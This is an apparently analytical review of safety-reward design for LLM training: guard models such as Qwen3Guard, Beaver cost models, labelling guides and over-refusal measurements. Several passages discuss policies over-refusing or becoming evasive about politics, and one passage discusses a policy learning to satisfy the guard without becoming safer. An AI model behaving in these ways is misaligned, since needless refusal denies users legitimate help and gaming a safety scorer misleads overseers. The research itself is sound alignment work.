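*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses guard verdicts in the training reward. Its method, ASCL, gives a reasoning model a tool for looking up 107 written safety rules in 21 categories and trains it to decide when to look them up. The model first learns to imitate about 3,500 examples and is then trained with reinforcement learning, where Qwen3Guard supplies most of the reward.

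For a harmful request, the policy gets 1.5 points if Qwen3Guard labels the response safe and 0 otherwise. For a legitimate request that only sounds dangerous, a safe response gets 0.5 points, and complying adds 1.0. Wang and colleagues subtract 0.4 for each faulty use of the tool, and they set the reward to zero if the model presents invented rules as ones it looked up.

By this arithmetic, a safe and helpful answer to a legitimate request earns 1.5 and a needless refusal earns 0.5. An answer that complies but is judged unsafe earns 1.0, twice as much as the refusal. That tradeoff may be reasonable for requests designed to be legitimate, but the researchers had to choose it in advance. A Lagrangian constraint would instead have kept raising the penalty for unsafe answers for as long as the average cost exceeded the budget.

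| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses: original model | 65.7% | 68.9% | 73.8% |
| after imitation | 96.0% | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| after reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Over-refusal: original model | 6.0% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| after imitation | 16.3% | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| after reinforcement learning | 6.0% | 4.3% | 5.8% |

Imitation produced nearly all the gain in safety but made over-refusal about three times as common. Reinforcement learning then brought over-refusal back to its starting level, or slightly below, while keeping the safety gain. So the guard was most useful here for distinguishing needless refusals from real help, which a harm score alone can't do. Reinforcement learning was not enough by itself, since the policies were more than ten points less safe at all three sizes when Wang and colleagues left out both the imitation stage and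 the tool.

Qwen3Guard also produced these percentages, so the judge was not independent of the reward. A policy that had learned to satisfy the guard without becoming safer would score just as well. Much of the drop in over-refusal also came from one benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, where the smallest policy's rate fell from 47.2% to 6.0%. The training data included legitimate requests from the same benchmark's larger collection. The reward experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* used other models as judges.

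### The missing constrained run

No published run seems to use a guard model such as Llama Guard, WildGuard or Qwen3Guard to supply the cost in a Lagrangian constraint, which is a serious gap in the case for reuse. A verdict used in the reward only has to favour better responses over worse ones, and the ASCL results show that Qwen3Guard's verdicts can do that. They do not show whether a multiplier that followed the guard's average verdict would settle at a sensible value.

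The nearest experiment is Han's, which uses an off-the-shelf scorer as the cost, with multipliers and budgets, but the main scorer is a general language model, Qwen3.5-4B, with no extra training. For each response, the scorer answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response gives real help with a harmful request or whether it declines. Han numbers the possible answers and turns the model's probabilities for those numbers into a score between 0 and 1, much as one would with a guard's "safe" and "unsafe". None of the questions asks whether the request itself is harmful, because scorers of this kind flag too many innocent requests, and a reward that depended on that judgement would push the policy towards refusing everything.

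The policy, Qwen3-VL-2B, takes images as well as text. Han set budgets of at most 10% harmful help on harmful requests and at most 10% refusals on legitimate ones, each with its own multiplier. An independent judge labelled the responses to 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts. Averaged over three runs, 8.9% of responses were harmful under standard GRPO without budgets, 7.6% with budgets and the scorer's raw probabilities, and 4.8% after Han corrected the level of those probabilities. Refusals rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on a set of 100 legitimate but risky-looking requests.

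The experiment is encouraging for reuse, since a scorer not trained for the purpose controlled a constraint. It also suggests that reuse still needs some labels. The correction depended on a judge model's labels for responses from a training run, and about 200 labels for each question were enough to bring the scorer's average close to the true rate. That is a tiny fraction of what the Peking group collected. Nobody seems to have tested whether a guard model would need more or less correction than a general model.

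### Borrowing the Beaver cost model

A developer can also reuse a cost model that another group trained for constrained RLHF. The Peking group has published several, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* uses one of them, beaver-7b-unified-cost, as the cost for Pythia-70m. Reusing a cost model saves as much annotation as using a guard model and, unlike most guards, provides a score trained on human rankings of severity.

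All the paper's runs needed only a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the borrowed models scored them for helpfulness and harm. The cost budget was zero, and before each policy update the multiplier took ten steps, each 0.5 times the average cost. If a batch has an average cost of +0.2, those ten steps raise the multiplier by 1, unless it reaches its cap first. In the second round of Safe RLHF, an average cost ten times as far over budget would have raised it by only about 0.02. With such large steps and a new batch each time, the multiplier may jump between low and high values rather than adjust gradually.

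The paper tracks the training objective, which combines reward and weighted cost. This is the right measure for its claim that the algorithm converges. But the off-the-shelf classifier produces the costs in that objective, so a falling curve can't show that the policy became safer by any measure other than that classifier.

A developer who borrows a cost model mainly loses the match between that model and the policy. In Safe RLHF, people labelled responses from Alpaca-7B and from the Beaver policies that descended from it. The borrowed model appears to be the one that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds to compare their policies, so its data at least covers more than one stage of training. But all those policies belong to one family and write in much the same way. Pythia-70m has a hundredth of their parameters and probably writes much less coherent text, which the labels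 do little to help the cost model judge. A large modern policy would cause the opposite problem, because its answers would be long and fluent, and harm in them may be harder to spot than in Alpaca's.

A borrowed cost model also stays fixed as the new policy learns, whereas Safe RLHF updated its cost model from round to round. If the new policy starts producing a kind of harmful answer that the borrowed model scores as safe, nothing in the training loop will correct the mistake.

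A company may be unable to use PKU-Alignment's cost model, because version 1.0 was released for non-commercial use only. Both a cost model and a guard model stay fixed during a training run, and neither will have been trained on the new policy's responses. But Qwen3Guard's training data included answers and reasoning traces from recent models, so it suits a policy trained today better than a cost model trained on data from Alpaca.

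## Whose labels define harm?

Anyone who uses a scorer as the cost also adopts the definition of harm behind its labels. The Peking group's guide for its annotators, for example, lists encouraging users to take part in demonstrations in the same category as arson and street shootings. Suppose a user asks what she can do about a new city law she opposes, and the policy's answer is to write to the council and join Saturday's demonstration. Most people would probably call that answer harmless, but an annotator who followed the guide literally would label it unsafe. A cost model trained on enough such labels would push the policy away from giving that answer.

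### How the Peking group labels a response

Ji and colleagues printed the guide in their BeaverTails paper. In the first stage, a question-answer pair is unsafe if it is risky in any one of the fourteen categories. A pair with a dangerous question can still be safe if the answer removes the risk. A passive answer can also make a pair unsafe. For example, if the user makes an antisemitic claim and the model replies "I agree!", the pair is unsafe because the model offered no rebuttal.

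Reasonable people could disagree with several of the guide's rules. Under the guide, a strong opinion on an unsettled question is unsafe, while a neutral summary of both sides is safe. An answer that repeats a true statistic about unemployment in a racial group without caution can be unsafe. The model must withhold personal information even from someone who claims to be a relative. Factual mistakes make an answer unsafe only when they concern safety, law or morality, so an answer that wrongly describes 6 January 2021 as the date of a Ukrainian presidential election counts as safe.

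The label also affects the harmlessness ranking. If the advice to demonstrate is labelled unsafe, it must rank as more harmful than a safe refusal to discuss the law. Between two safe responses, the guide ranks the more neutral and less legally risky one higher. It also ranks an answer with advice, facts and moral guidance above a bare refusal. The harmlessness ranking therefore rewards some kinds of useful content, although it is meant to measure only harm.

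The researchers set this standard, and the crowdworkers learned to apply it. A contractor tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers. The researchers also required 90% agreement in their spot checks, and they rejected every batch for the first two weeks. They and the crowdworkers disagreed about whether an incorrect answer is also harmful, and about how a model should handle subjects such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, partly because the researchers had split one broad judgement into the fourteen categories. These human labels therefore mostly record how well seventy people applied a small research team's rules, rather than what those seventy people find harmful.

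Dai and colleagues used the same categories and checks for Safe RLHF. They found that crowdworkers could have trouble separating harmlessness from helpfulness and needed written examples to do it.

### How often the crowdworkers agreed

In the larger of the two BeaverTails releases, an average of 3.34 crowdworkers labelled each question-answer pair. They agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two responses was more harmful. About 55% of the labels were "unsafe", so two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree about 51% of the time on safety, and two people ranking at random would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was therefore about 31 points above chance for the safety labels but only 11 for the rankings.

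Dai and colleagues report 66.53% agreement on "safety", against 61.65% for a single combined preference. The 66.53% probably describes rankings, since it is much closer to the BeaverTails figure for rankings than to the one for safety labels. If so, the comparison with the combined preference is fair, because both figures concern a choice between two responses. But the 66.53% then doesn't measure how often the Safe RLHF crowdworkers agreed that a response was unsafe, the judgement that sets the zero of the cost.

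The 81.68% also gives a rough idea of how reliable one person's label is. Suppose each crowdworker gives the label the guide intends with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8168

which gives p ≈ 0.90. This is close to the 88% to 92% agreement that the researchers eventually measured in their own checks. On the same assumptions, a majority vote of three people would be right about 97% of the time. Repeated labels could therefore remove most of the random noise, but the smaller BeaverTails release has only one crowdworker's label for each pair.

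Repeated labels can't correct a mistake in the guide. One of its examples of dangerous misinformation is an answer that tells a user it is safe to eat 4,000 milligrams of salt. Common health advice allows adults five grams a day, so four grams is within the limit. Whoever wrote the example may have been thinking of sodium. Crowdworkers who learned the guide well would agree on the wrong label, and their agreement would be mistaken for accuracy. The same applies to the rule about demonstrations. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their crowdworkers had similar cultural backgrounds, which makes shared mistakes more likely and harder to notice.

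### Severity levels and AI annotators

The Peking group's later dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, has safety labels for 265,000 question-answer pairs. It replaces the fourteen categories with nineteen, including "disrupting public order" and "endangering national security", so the advice to join a demonstration might still count as unsafe. Each unsafe pair also gets one of three severity levels:

- Minor harm affects individuals briefly, and they recover without outside help.
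- Moderate harm usually breaks the law, and may seriously hurt individuals or have limited effects on groups. It needs government or professional intervention.
- Severe harm is widespread and lasting, often affects whole groups, and needs a national or international response.

These severity levels record what a plain safety label leaves out, but they are hard to predict. The classifier the group trained on them had an F1 of 0.81 for moderate harm, 0.67 for severe harm and 0.49 for minor harm, and it missed more than half of the minor cases.

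*PKU-SafeRLHF* reports that 28 annotators labelled its data jointly with an AI system, and that this made the labels more consistent. The labels may be better as a result, but AI suggestions can also raise consistency by drawing different people towards the same answer. Language models also wrote most of the prompts, with Alpaca3-70B producing 63.6% and an uncensored version of WizardLM another 14.0%. A cost model trained on this data would learn from human judgements, but AI would have influenced both those judgements and the prompts.

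### Comparisons without a definition of harm

The guide's rules are debatable, but having no rules causes worse problems. When Anthropic built its Helpful and Harmless dataset, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful behaviour and then picked the more harmful of two responses, with no guidelines on what counted as harm. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, labelled about 4,200 of the responses judged less harmful. Of these, 43.7% were still harmful and had been preferred only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to give a usable answer, for example by repeating the question. In the remaining 11.8%, which the researchers considered acceptable, the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem.

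This audit covers Anthropic's comparisons, so its error rates don't apply to BeaverTails, where people also label each response for safety. It does show how often a comparison without such labels can fail to reveal a harmful response.

Chehbouni and colleagues also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness half of the data than in the helpfulness half. Models trained on the dataset were more overcautious about some demographic groups than others. BeaverTails took many of its questions from a related Anthropic collection of red-teaming prompts, so it could have a similar imbalance. If most of the questions that mention a group are hostile, a scorer can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of harm even when every label is correct.

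### How guard models get their labels

A response can pass through Qwen3Guard's labelling without any person reading it. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team had several of its own models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B, label each unlabelled text, and combined their labels by a vote. The team used a small set of human labels as a reference, and the combined labels matched the human validation labels with an F1 above 0.9. The team's written rules have no category for peaceful demonstrations, so the models would probably label the advice to attend one as safe.

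To find controversial cases, the team then split the data into two halves and trained two kinds of classifier on the first half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. One kind tended to classify borderline text as unsafe, and the other as safe. The team ran both on the second half and labelled text "controversial" where the two classifications differed, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The report contradicts itself about which proportions produced the strict classifier, so anyone repeating the method would have to test both. Finally, the team used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct errors in the labels.

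"Controversial" therefore means that a classifier's verdict on the text depends on the balance of its training data. People may often disagree about the same texts, but the procedure doesn't check this. If the Qwen models all share a blind spot, the strict and loose classifiers will probably inherit it and agree with each other.

Other developers rely more on people. Meta's red team labelled the data for the first Llama Guard. IBM began with 7,000 prompts and responses for its guard models and had three people label each one independently (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024, *Granite Guardian*). The eighteen annotators listed in the paper all lived in the United States. Their instructions covered six categories of harm, plus anything "unsafe by common-sense", so the verdict on a demonstration would partly depend on what the annotators considered common sense.

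Agreement scores for responses were between 0.81 and 0.89 in most of IBM's categories, but only 0.69 on whether the response was a refusal. This matters to a developer who wants a second constraint on refusals, because people often disagree about what counts as a refusal. In the next phase, Padhi and colleagues added synthetic data. They also ran an early version of the guard on new text and sent annotators 1,000 examples on which its confidence was close to 50%. A developer could choose responses for a cost model the same way, so that annotators work on the cases that are hardest for the current scorer.

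Trained cost models and off-the-shelf guards usually differ in whose rules their labels follow. They can't be divided into human-labelled and machine-labelled, because people labelled much of the data for some guards, and the Peking group brought AI into its own annotation in 2024.

### Four responses under three sets of rules

The table shows how a careful reader would probably judge four invented or published examples under each document's written rules. The trained models may behave differently.

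| Response | BeaverTails guide | Qwen3Guard rules | Granite Guardian guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises the user to join a peaceful demonstration | Unsafe: listed with violence and incitement | Safe: no matching category | Probably safe |
| Argues that private gun ownership should end | Unsafe: strong opinion on a controversial topic | Safe: no matching category | Probably safe |
| Wrongly describes a Ukrainian election on 6 January 2021 | Safe: the error doesn't concern safety, law or morality | Possibly unsafe: false information about historical events | Probably safe |
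| Prints the full lyrics of a copyrighted song | Probably unsafe: copyright can count as property crime | Unsafe: copyright violation | Unclear: could count as unethical behaviour |

The BeaverTails guide is stricter than Qwen3Guard's rules about opinions and protest but less strict about political falsehoods, at least when they are deliberate and could deceive the public. Changing the threshold on either scorer would therefore not turn one definition into the other. With a lower threshold, Qwen3Guard would flag more text that it already scores as suspicious, but it might never flag an ordinary opinion on gun control.

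These differences matter more in constrained training than in a filter. A filter with a rule against political opinions blocks individual answers, and an operator can review the complaints and change the rule. In training, the cost influences which answers the policy learns to write, so the developer would have to retrain the policy to undo the effect. The developer also might not notice that the policy had become evasive about politics, because evasive answers would have a low cost.

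### Guards on the Peking group's tests

One way to measure the gap between definitions is to test guards on responses that the Peking group has labelled. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes two such tests:

| Guard model | SafeRLHF test (F1) | BeaverTails test (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 45.2 | 67.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 42.5 | 68.6 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 64.2 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B, strict) | 66.6 | 86.1 |
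| Qwen3Guard (8B, loose) | 64.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B, strict) | 70.5 | 86.6 |

The BeaverTails test uses labels from the process described above. For the SafeRLHF test, the Qwen team cites a 2025 paper by Ji and others rather than the original Safe RLHF paper, so the responses very probably come from the later dataset with nineteen categories and AI-assisted labels. The team generally followed the settings WildGuard's developers used for English tests.

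Every guard in the table scores between 16 and 27 points lower on the SafeRLHF test. Because the drop affects all of them, a difference between the tests is a more likely cause than a weakness of any one guard. Strict mode, which treats controversial responses as unsafe, raises the largest Qwen3Guard's score by 6.3 points on SafeRLHF but only 1.1 on BeaverTails. Given how F1 is calculated, the rise on SafeRLHF is possible only if at least 32% of the controversial responses there are labeled unsafe. The SafeRLHF test may therefore contain more borderline material that its annotators judged harmful.

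A guard's score also depends on exactly which responses it is tested on. On the test in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, the original Llama Guard has an F1 of 0.71 and Llama Guard 2 has 0.87. Llama Guard 3 is newer, so its ability to judge the same kind of response is unlikely to have really fallen by half.

F1 can change a great deal without any change in the guard. In the Peking group's test, Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 10.7% of safe ones. From its precision, about 45% of the responses in the test must have been unsafe. Now apply the same guard, with the same error rates, to 1,000 responses of which only 100 are unsafe. It catches 87 of them and wrongly flags about 96 of the other 900, so

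F1 = (2 × 87) / (183 flagged + 100 unsafe) ≈ 0.61

down from 0.87. Its accuracy barely moves, from 88% to 89%. This is why a guard's F1 can't be set beside the 95.62% or 85.88% accuracy of a Safe RLHF cost model. The two measures respond differently to the share of unsafe responses, and that share differed between the datasets.

The cost model also had an easier task. Its test responses came from the same policies as its training responses, and the same crowdworkers labelled both under the same guide. A guard has to predict the decisions of people whose rules it may never have seen. The 95.62% is also oddly high, well above the 81.68% agreement between crowdworkers. Each response appears in several pairs, so if the researchers split the data by pair rather than by prompt, the cost model could have been trained on some of its test responses and their labels. Cleaner labels in the first round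 could also explain the gap. A fair comparison would run the cost model and the guards on new responses and report the same error rates for each.

### What a low F1 can mean

A guard can score badly because the human labels are noisy, because its own rules differ, or because it makes mistakes. On the Peking group's test, a classifier trained on the group's own labels had an F1 of 0.93. Random errors in the test labels would have lowered that score too, so they can't explain why the original Llama Guard scored only 0.71. The gap between the two must come from different rules or from the guard's mistakes. But the 0.93 doesn't prove that the labels are right, since a classifier can learn its annotators' consistent errors.

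Precision and recall together sometimes show that a classifier's definition of harm differs from the annotators'. In the same test, OpenAI's Moderation API flagged only 5% of the responses that the annotators considered unsafe, but the annotators agreed with 96% of its flags. A much narrower definition of harm would produce this pattern, although a high threshold could too. Ji and colleagues had already found that the API flagged none of Alpaca's responses in several categories, including terrorism and privacy violation, while human annotators, GPT-4 and the group's own classifier each flagged at least half of them. The API at the time covered only hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, so drug recipes were outside its scope.

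Qwen3Guard shows the effect of the labeling rule more cleanly, because a developer can change how it treats controversial text without changing the model. Switching from loose to strict mode lowers the largest version's F1 from 81.3 to 68.8 on OpenAI's test of user prompts, but raises it from 76.0 to 91.4 on Aegis, another test of prompts. The Qwen team also found that definitions of harm conflict less over responses than over prompts, which helps anyone who wants to use a guard as the cost.

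A high F1 can also mislead, because the two sources of labels can overlap. The Peking group trained moderation classifiers on BeaverTails and later on *PKU-SafeRLHF*. A developer who used one of them to check a Beaver cost model would be comparing two models trained on labels from the same annotators. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* does not name the human-labelled training datasets in its account of data collection, so BeaverTails could be among them. The Qwen team did use BeaverTails for evaluation, and took prompts from its test set to build the test of reasoning traces. Granite Guardian and BeaverTails both started with prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming work, so they may miss the same kinds of harm.

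F1 alone can't show which explanation applies to a particular guard. Llama Guard 3's F1 of 45.2 would be alarming if the guard had missed bomb recipes, but much less so if it had not flagged opinions about gun control. To find out, a developer could collect responses on which the guard and the human labels disagree, and ask several people who worked on neither the guard nor the labels to judge them under the rules the finished policy should follow. A few hundred cases would show how often the guard was wrong, how often the original label was wrong, and how often both had correctly applied rules that the developer doesn't want.

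## Does a cost need rankings, or are safe and unsafe labels enough?

Annotators who agree on what counts as harm can still record it either as safety labels or as rankings. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house. One response gives complete instructions, and another only remarks that people forget to lock their windows. If both are labelled unsafe, only a harmlessness ranking records that the complete instructions are worse. Dai and colleagues use rankings for the direction of improvement and labels for the boundary between safe and unsafe. Pandit and colleagues argue that rankings damage the cost model's score, and they train theirs on labels alone. Guard models also learn from labels without rankings, so if a cost needs rankings, they may not be able to supply one.

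### A classifier's logits as the cost

Dai and colleagues tested their view by training a policy with a safety classifier's logits as the cost. A logit is the raw number a classifier computes before converting it to a probability. For a choice between safe and unsafe, it equals the log-odds. The researchers report that using the logits improved harmlessness much less than using the full cost model did.

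The evidence is thin. Dai and colleagues show the result in a figure of win rates against Alpaca-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, but give no number for it in the text. They say little about the classifier beyond citing an earlier DeepMind paper that used a similar signal. The classifier was not a general guard model such as Llama Guard, which came out about two months after their paper.

Missing rankings could explain the result, because nearly half of the first round's labelled pairs contained two unsafe responses. But the scale of the classifier's logits could also explain it. If the logits were half as large as the cost model's scores, the same multiplier would produce half the penalty. The comparison is fair only if the researchers adjusted the multiplier's settings for the classifier, and they don't mention doing so.

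### A cost model trained on labels alone

Pandit and colleagues built their cost model from Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse dangerous requests. They trained only its last six layers and a new output layer, using the standard loss for a binary classifier. The cost is the predicted probability that a response is unsafe, and a response with a cost above 0.5 counts as unsafe.

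The training data contained only 2,500 labelled responses, from a collection of about 3,680. A human expert wrote and labelled roughly 2,280 of these. The rest included 650 examples from language models, 550 from the Safe RLHF dataset and 200 built around jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. The researchers deliberately included safe responses with alarming words in them, because they believe that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords more than to meaning. They give examples such as these:

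| Request | Response | Safe RLHF cost model | Label-only cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of "killing time" at the airport | Suggests reading and people-watching | 0.586 | 0.018 |
| How investigators detect poison | Describes laboratory tests | 0.598 | 0.02 |
| How a character in a novel could pick a lock | Claims it is impossible without a lockpick | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| A good place to commit a murder | Refuses and suggests seeking help | 0.985 | 0.076 |

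An appendix gives 0.005 for the lock example. Safe RLHF's cost is unbounded, so the researchers probably converted it to a number between 0 and 1, but they don't explain how.

These are bad mistakes if the scores are right. The refusal to discuss murder scores higher than a response with real advice on smuggling information past surveillance, which gets 0.839, so no single threshold could accept the refusal and still catch the smuggling advice. A cost model takes both the request and the response as input, so the word "murder" in the question may be raising the score.

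But the ranking term doesn't obviously cause this fault. If "poison" appears mostly in unsafe training examples, a classifier trained only on labels can learn the same shortcut. Adding safe examples that contain alarming words directly addresses the problem, and would probably help a cost model trained on rankings too.

### How the two cost models compared

In the main comparison, both cost models scored both policies' responses to 1,000 prompts, and people checked the responses that each model classified as safe. Among the Safe RLHF policy's responses, the label-only cost model classified 786 as safe, and people confirmed 714 (90.8%). Safe RLHF's own cost model classified only 94 as safe, and people confirmed 86 (91.5%). The two models' "safe" classifications were therefore about equally reliable, but Safe RLHF's cost model made far fewer of them. Pandit and colleagues claim to be about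 eight times as efficient at identifying unsafe responses, but that figure seems to come from dividing 714 by 86, which are counts of *safe* responses.

They also used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. Their label-only cost model scored 0.91 on the Safe RLHF policy's responses and 0.96 on their own policy's, while Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32. Those low scores suggest that Safe RLHF's model flagged nearly everything. But judging by the published counts, the measure rises whenever a scorer calls a response safe, whether or not people agree. A scorer that called everything safe would get 1.0. The human judges scored only 0.89 and 0.92, so the label-only model's higher scores partly reflect leniency.

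In a third test, the researchers held the training data constant by retraining their label-only cost model on Safe RLHF's training data. They then tested it and Safe RLHF's model on 1,000 labelled responses from the same source. The label-only model correctly classified 444 of 466 safe responses and 526 of 534 unsafe ones, an accuracy of 97.0%. Safe RLHF's model correctly classified all 534 unsafe responses but only 44 of the safe ones, an accuracy of 57.8%, compared with 53.4% for labelling every response unsafe.

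That 57.8% is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of about 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues measured on their own test sets. Harder examples could explain some of the gap, but a wrong input format or a misplaced threshold could also produce it. Pandit and colleagues report verdicts at only one threshold, so we can't tell from their result whether the model ranks responses poorly or its zero is in the wrong place. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 57.8% is weak evidence against training on rankings.

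### The cost model and the penalty

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty, so the finished policies differ in more than their cost models. On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the new policy to the Safe RLHF policy in about 54% of comparisons for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. The paper's abstract reports approximately 60% for both.

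To separate the two changes, the researchers trained a policy for each combination of cost model and penalty method. People judged the responses to prompts from the researchers' own collection and to 200 from JailbreakBench, a public test of resistance to jailbreaks:

| Cost model | Method | Own prompts: safe | JailbreakBench: safe | JailbreakBench: safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
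| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Label-only | Multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Label-only | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

With the multiplier kept, the label-only cost model raised safety on JailbreakBench by 14.0 points. The fixed penalty alone raised it by 10.5. The two changes together added 34.5 points, ten more than the sum of their separate gains, so most of the full method's advantage can't be credited to the cost model alone. On the researchers' own prompts, changing only the cost model added 11.3 points, compared with 29.6 for the full method.

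WildGuard, which was not used in training, also classified the JailbreakBench responses. Its results put the four policies in the same order and showed a similar gain from changing only the cost model (53.0% to 68.0%). So the improvement is probably real, at least on these prompts.

The cause is less clear, because dropping the rankings was only one of several differences between the cost models. The label-only model started from a chat model with safety training, while Safe RLHF's started from plain LLaMA. The label-only model's training data also included jailbreak prompts modeled on JailbreakBench, which gave it an advantage on that test. A fair test of rankings would be to train the same starting model twice on the same responses, with and without the ranking term.

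The penalties are also hard to compare. The fixed penalty had a weight of 20, whereas Dai and colleagues started their multiplier at 0.5 or 1, so the larger weight may explain much of the fixed penalty's effect. The listed threshold for the average cost is −0.4 or −0.5, but the cost is a probability, so its average can't be negative. If the budget was set to that value, the penalty never switched off. More likely, the sign follows Dai and colleagues' notation for d, and the budget was 0.4 or 0.5.

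In human comparisons, Pandit and colleagues' label-only policy beat SACPO, an earlier method that trains a policy on preference comparisons in successive steps, about 60% of the time for helpfulness but only 52% for harmlessness. The label-only cost model classified 922 of SACPO's 1,172 responses as safe, compared with 919 for the label-only policy, so learning from comparisons evidently doesn't have to make a policy less safe.

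### Fifteen rankings and thirty labels

Pandit and colleagues also object to rankings on mathematical grounds. If annotators rank k responses to a prompt, they produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. Five responses give ten comparisons and five labels, and the imbalance grows with k. The researchers argue that the comparisons can therefore outweigh the labels and push a safe response's cost above zero.

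Their example has two safe responses. One is very safe, with its cost C₁ fixed at −0.9. Annotators consistently rank the other as more harmful, so the ranking term pushes its cost C₂ up while the safety label pushes it down. With two ranking terms for every label term, the loss is lowest when C₂ is about +0.1. Because that cost is positive, the cost model classifies the safe response as unsafe.

The loss that Dai and colleagues published doesn't have this imbalance. It adds a label term for each of the two responses in every pair, so there are always twice as many label terms as ranking terms. For example, six responses make 15 pairs, which contribute 15 ranking terms and 30 label terms. Each response appears in five pairs, so its label counts five times. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) restates the loss in the same form.

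With this count, the same example gives a different answer. Every comparison between the two responses now comes with a label term for the second one. The upward and downward pushes on its cost balance when

σ(C₁ − C₂) = σ(C₂)

which means that C₁ − C₂ = C₂, and so C₂ = C₁/2 = −0.45. The response stays on the safe side of zero, and repeating the comparison makes no difference because both pushes grow together.

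The result doesn't depend on the choice of −0.9. When a safe response has a cost of zero, its label pushes the cost down with strength σ(0) = 0.5. The ranking pushes it up with strength σ(C₁), which is less than 0.5 whenever the safer response has a negative cost. A real cost model can still make mistakes because one network has to fit thousands of responses at once, not because of the number of comparisons. The objection would apply if a developer counted each response's label only once.

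A second calculation in the same paper puts the safe response where Dai and colleagues put the more harmful one. Pandit and colleagues consider a safe response with a cost of −0.916 and an unsafe one with a cost of 2.609, and calculate a Safe RLHF loss of 12.212 even though the costs are in the right order. With the two responses in the correct positions, the loss is about 0.44.

### Ranking two harmless responses

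Pandit and colleagues also object to ranking two harmless responses, because the less safe one must get a higher cost. That cost can still be negative, which labels the response safe. For example, costs of −4 for a refusal and −1 for a careful explanation satisfy the ranking and both safety labels.

The policy is trained to lower its cost, so while the multiplier is above zero, it gains by moving from a response with a cost of −1 to one with a cost of −4, even though both are safe. If annotators tend to rank bland answers as less harmful, training will favour blandness even where there was no harm to remove. The BeaverTails guide partly reduces this risk by ranking useful advice and facts above a bare refusal.

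The rankings are also noisy, because crowdworkers in BeaverTails agreed on them much less often than on safety labels. By the third round of Safe RLHF, most pairs contained two safe responses, and ranking those couldn't directly reduce the number of unsafe responses. A developer could reasonably stop ranking those pairs and continue ranking pairs of unsafe responses.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) still combines the two kinds of supervision, training a cost model for simulated control and driving tasks with both a pairwise preference loss and a safety loss. But it generates the preferences from the true costs, which nobody has for harmful text, so its results provide little evidence about whether noisy human rankings are worth collecting.

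### What labels leave out

For some goals, labels are enough in theory. *BSO* (2026) trains a policy from helpfulness preferences and safety labels, without harmlessness rankings. The method subtracts a fixed penalty P from the reward of every unsafe response, and the best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − P · s(x, y)) / β)

where r is the helpfulness reward and s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. As P grows, the probability of every unsafe response falls towards zero. If none remain, it doesn't matter which was worst.

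With a finite penalty, the policy still gives some unsafe responses. Two unsafe responses to the same prompt have the same penalty, so it cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose complete burglary instructions have a helpfulness reward of 3, the remark about windows has a reward of 1, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of the full instructions over the remark by e², or about 7.4, whatever the value of P. The policy becomes less likely to give either response, but when it does give an unsafe one, it tends to give the more helpful one, which is probably also more dangerous. A cost that reflected severity could reverse that preference.

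Training on safety labels also doesn't guarantee that a score of zero will separate safe responses from unsafe ones. *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* (2025) uses safety labels to train a model that ranks several candidate responses. If two of four candidates are safe, each safe one has a target probability of 0.5 and each unsafe one has a target of 0. The model learns to rank safe responses above unsafe ones, but adding a constant to all four scores leaves the loss unchanged. The scores could help choose a response, but on their own they would be a poor basis for a budget. A guard model avoids this problem because it is trained to classify each response separately.

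### Using a guard model without rankings

Dai and colleagues' result suggests that a guard model may work poorly as the cost when a policy often gives unsafe answers, because the guard's log-odds may not distinguish very harmful answers from mildly harmful ones. This matters less for a policy that is already fairly safe, because few pairs of its responses contain two unsafe ones.

Pandit and colleagues' experiment is more encouraging, especially the run that combined their cost model with a Lagrange multiplier. Their cost model, like the first Llama Guard, was a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on safety labels, and the resulting policy was safer than the one trained with Safe RLHF's cost model. But they trained it for that experiment on prompts similar to the test prompts, an advantage an off-the-shelf guard wouldn't have. The argument about counting comparisons doesn't favour a guard either, because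 Safe RLHF's published loss doesn't have the flaw.

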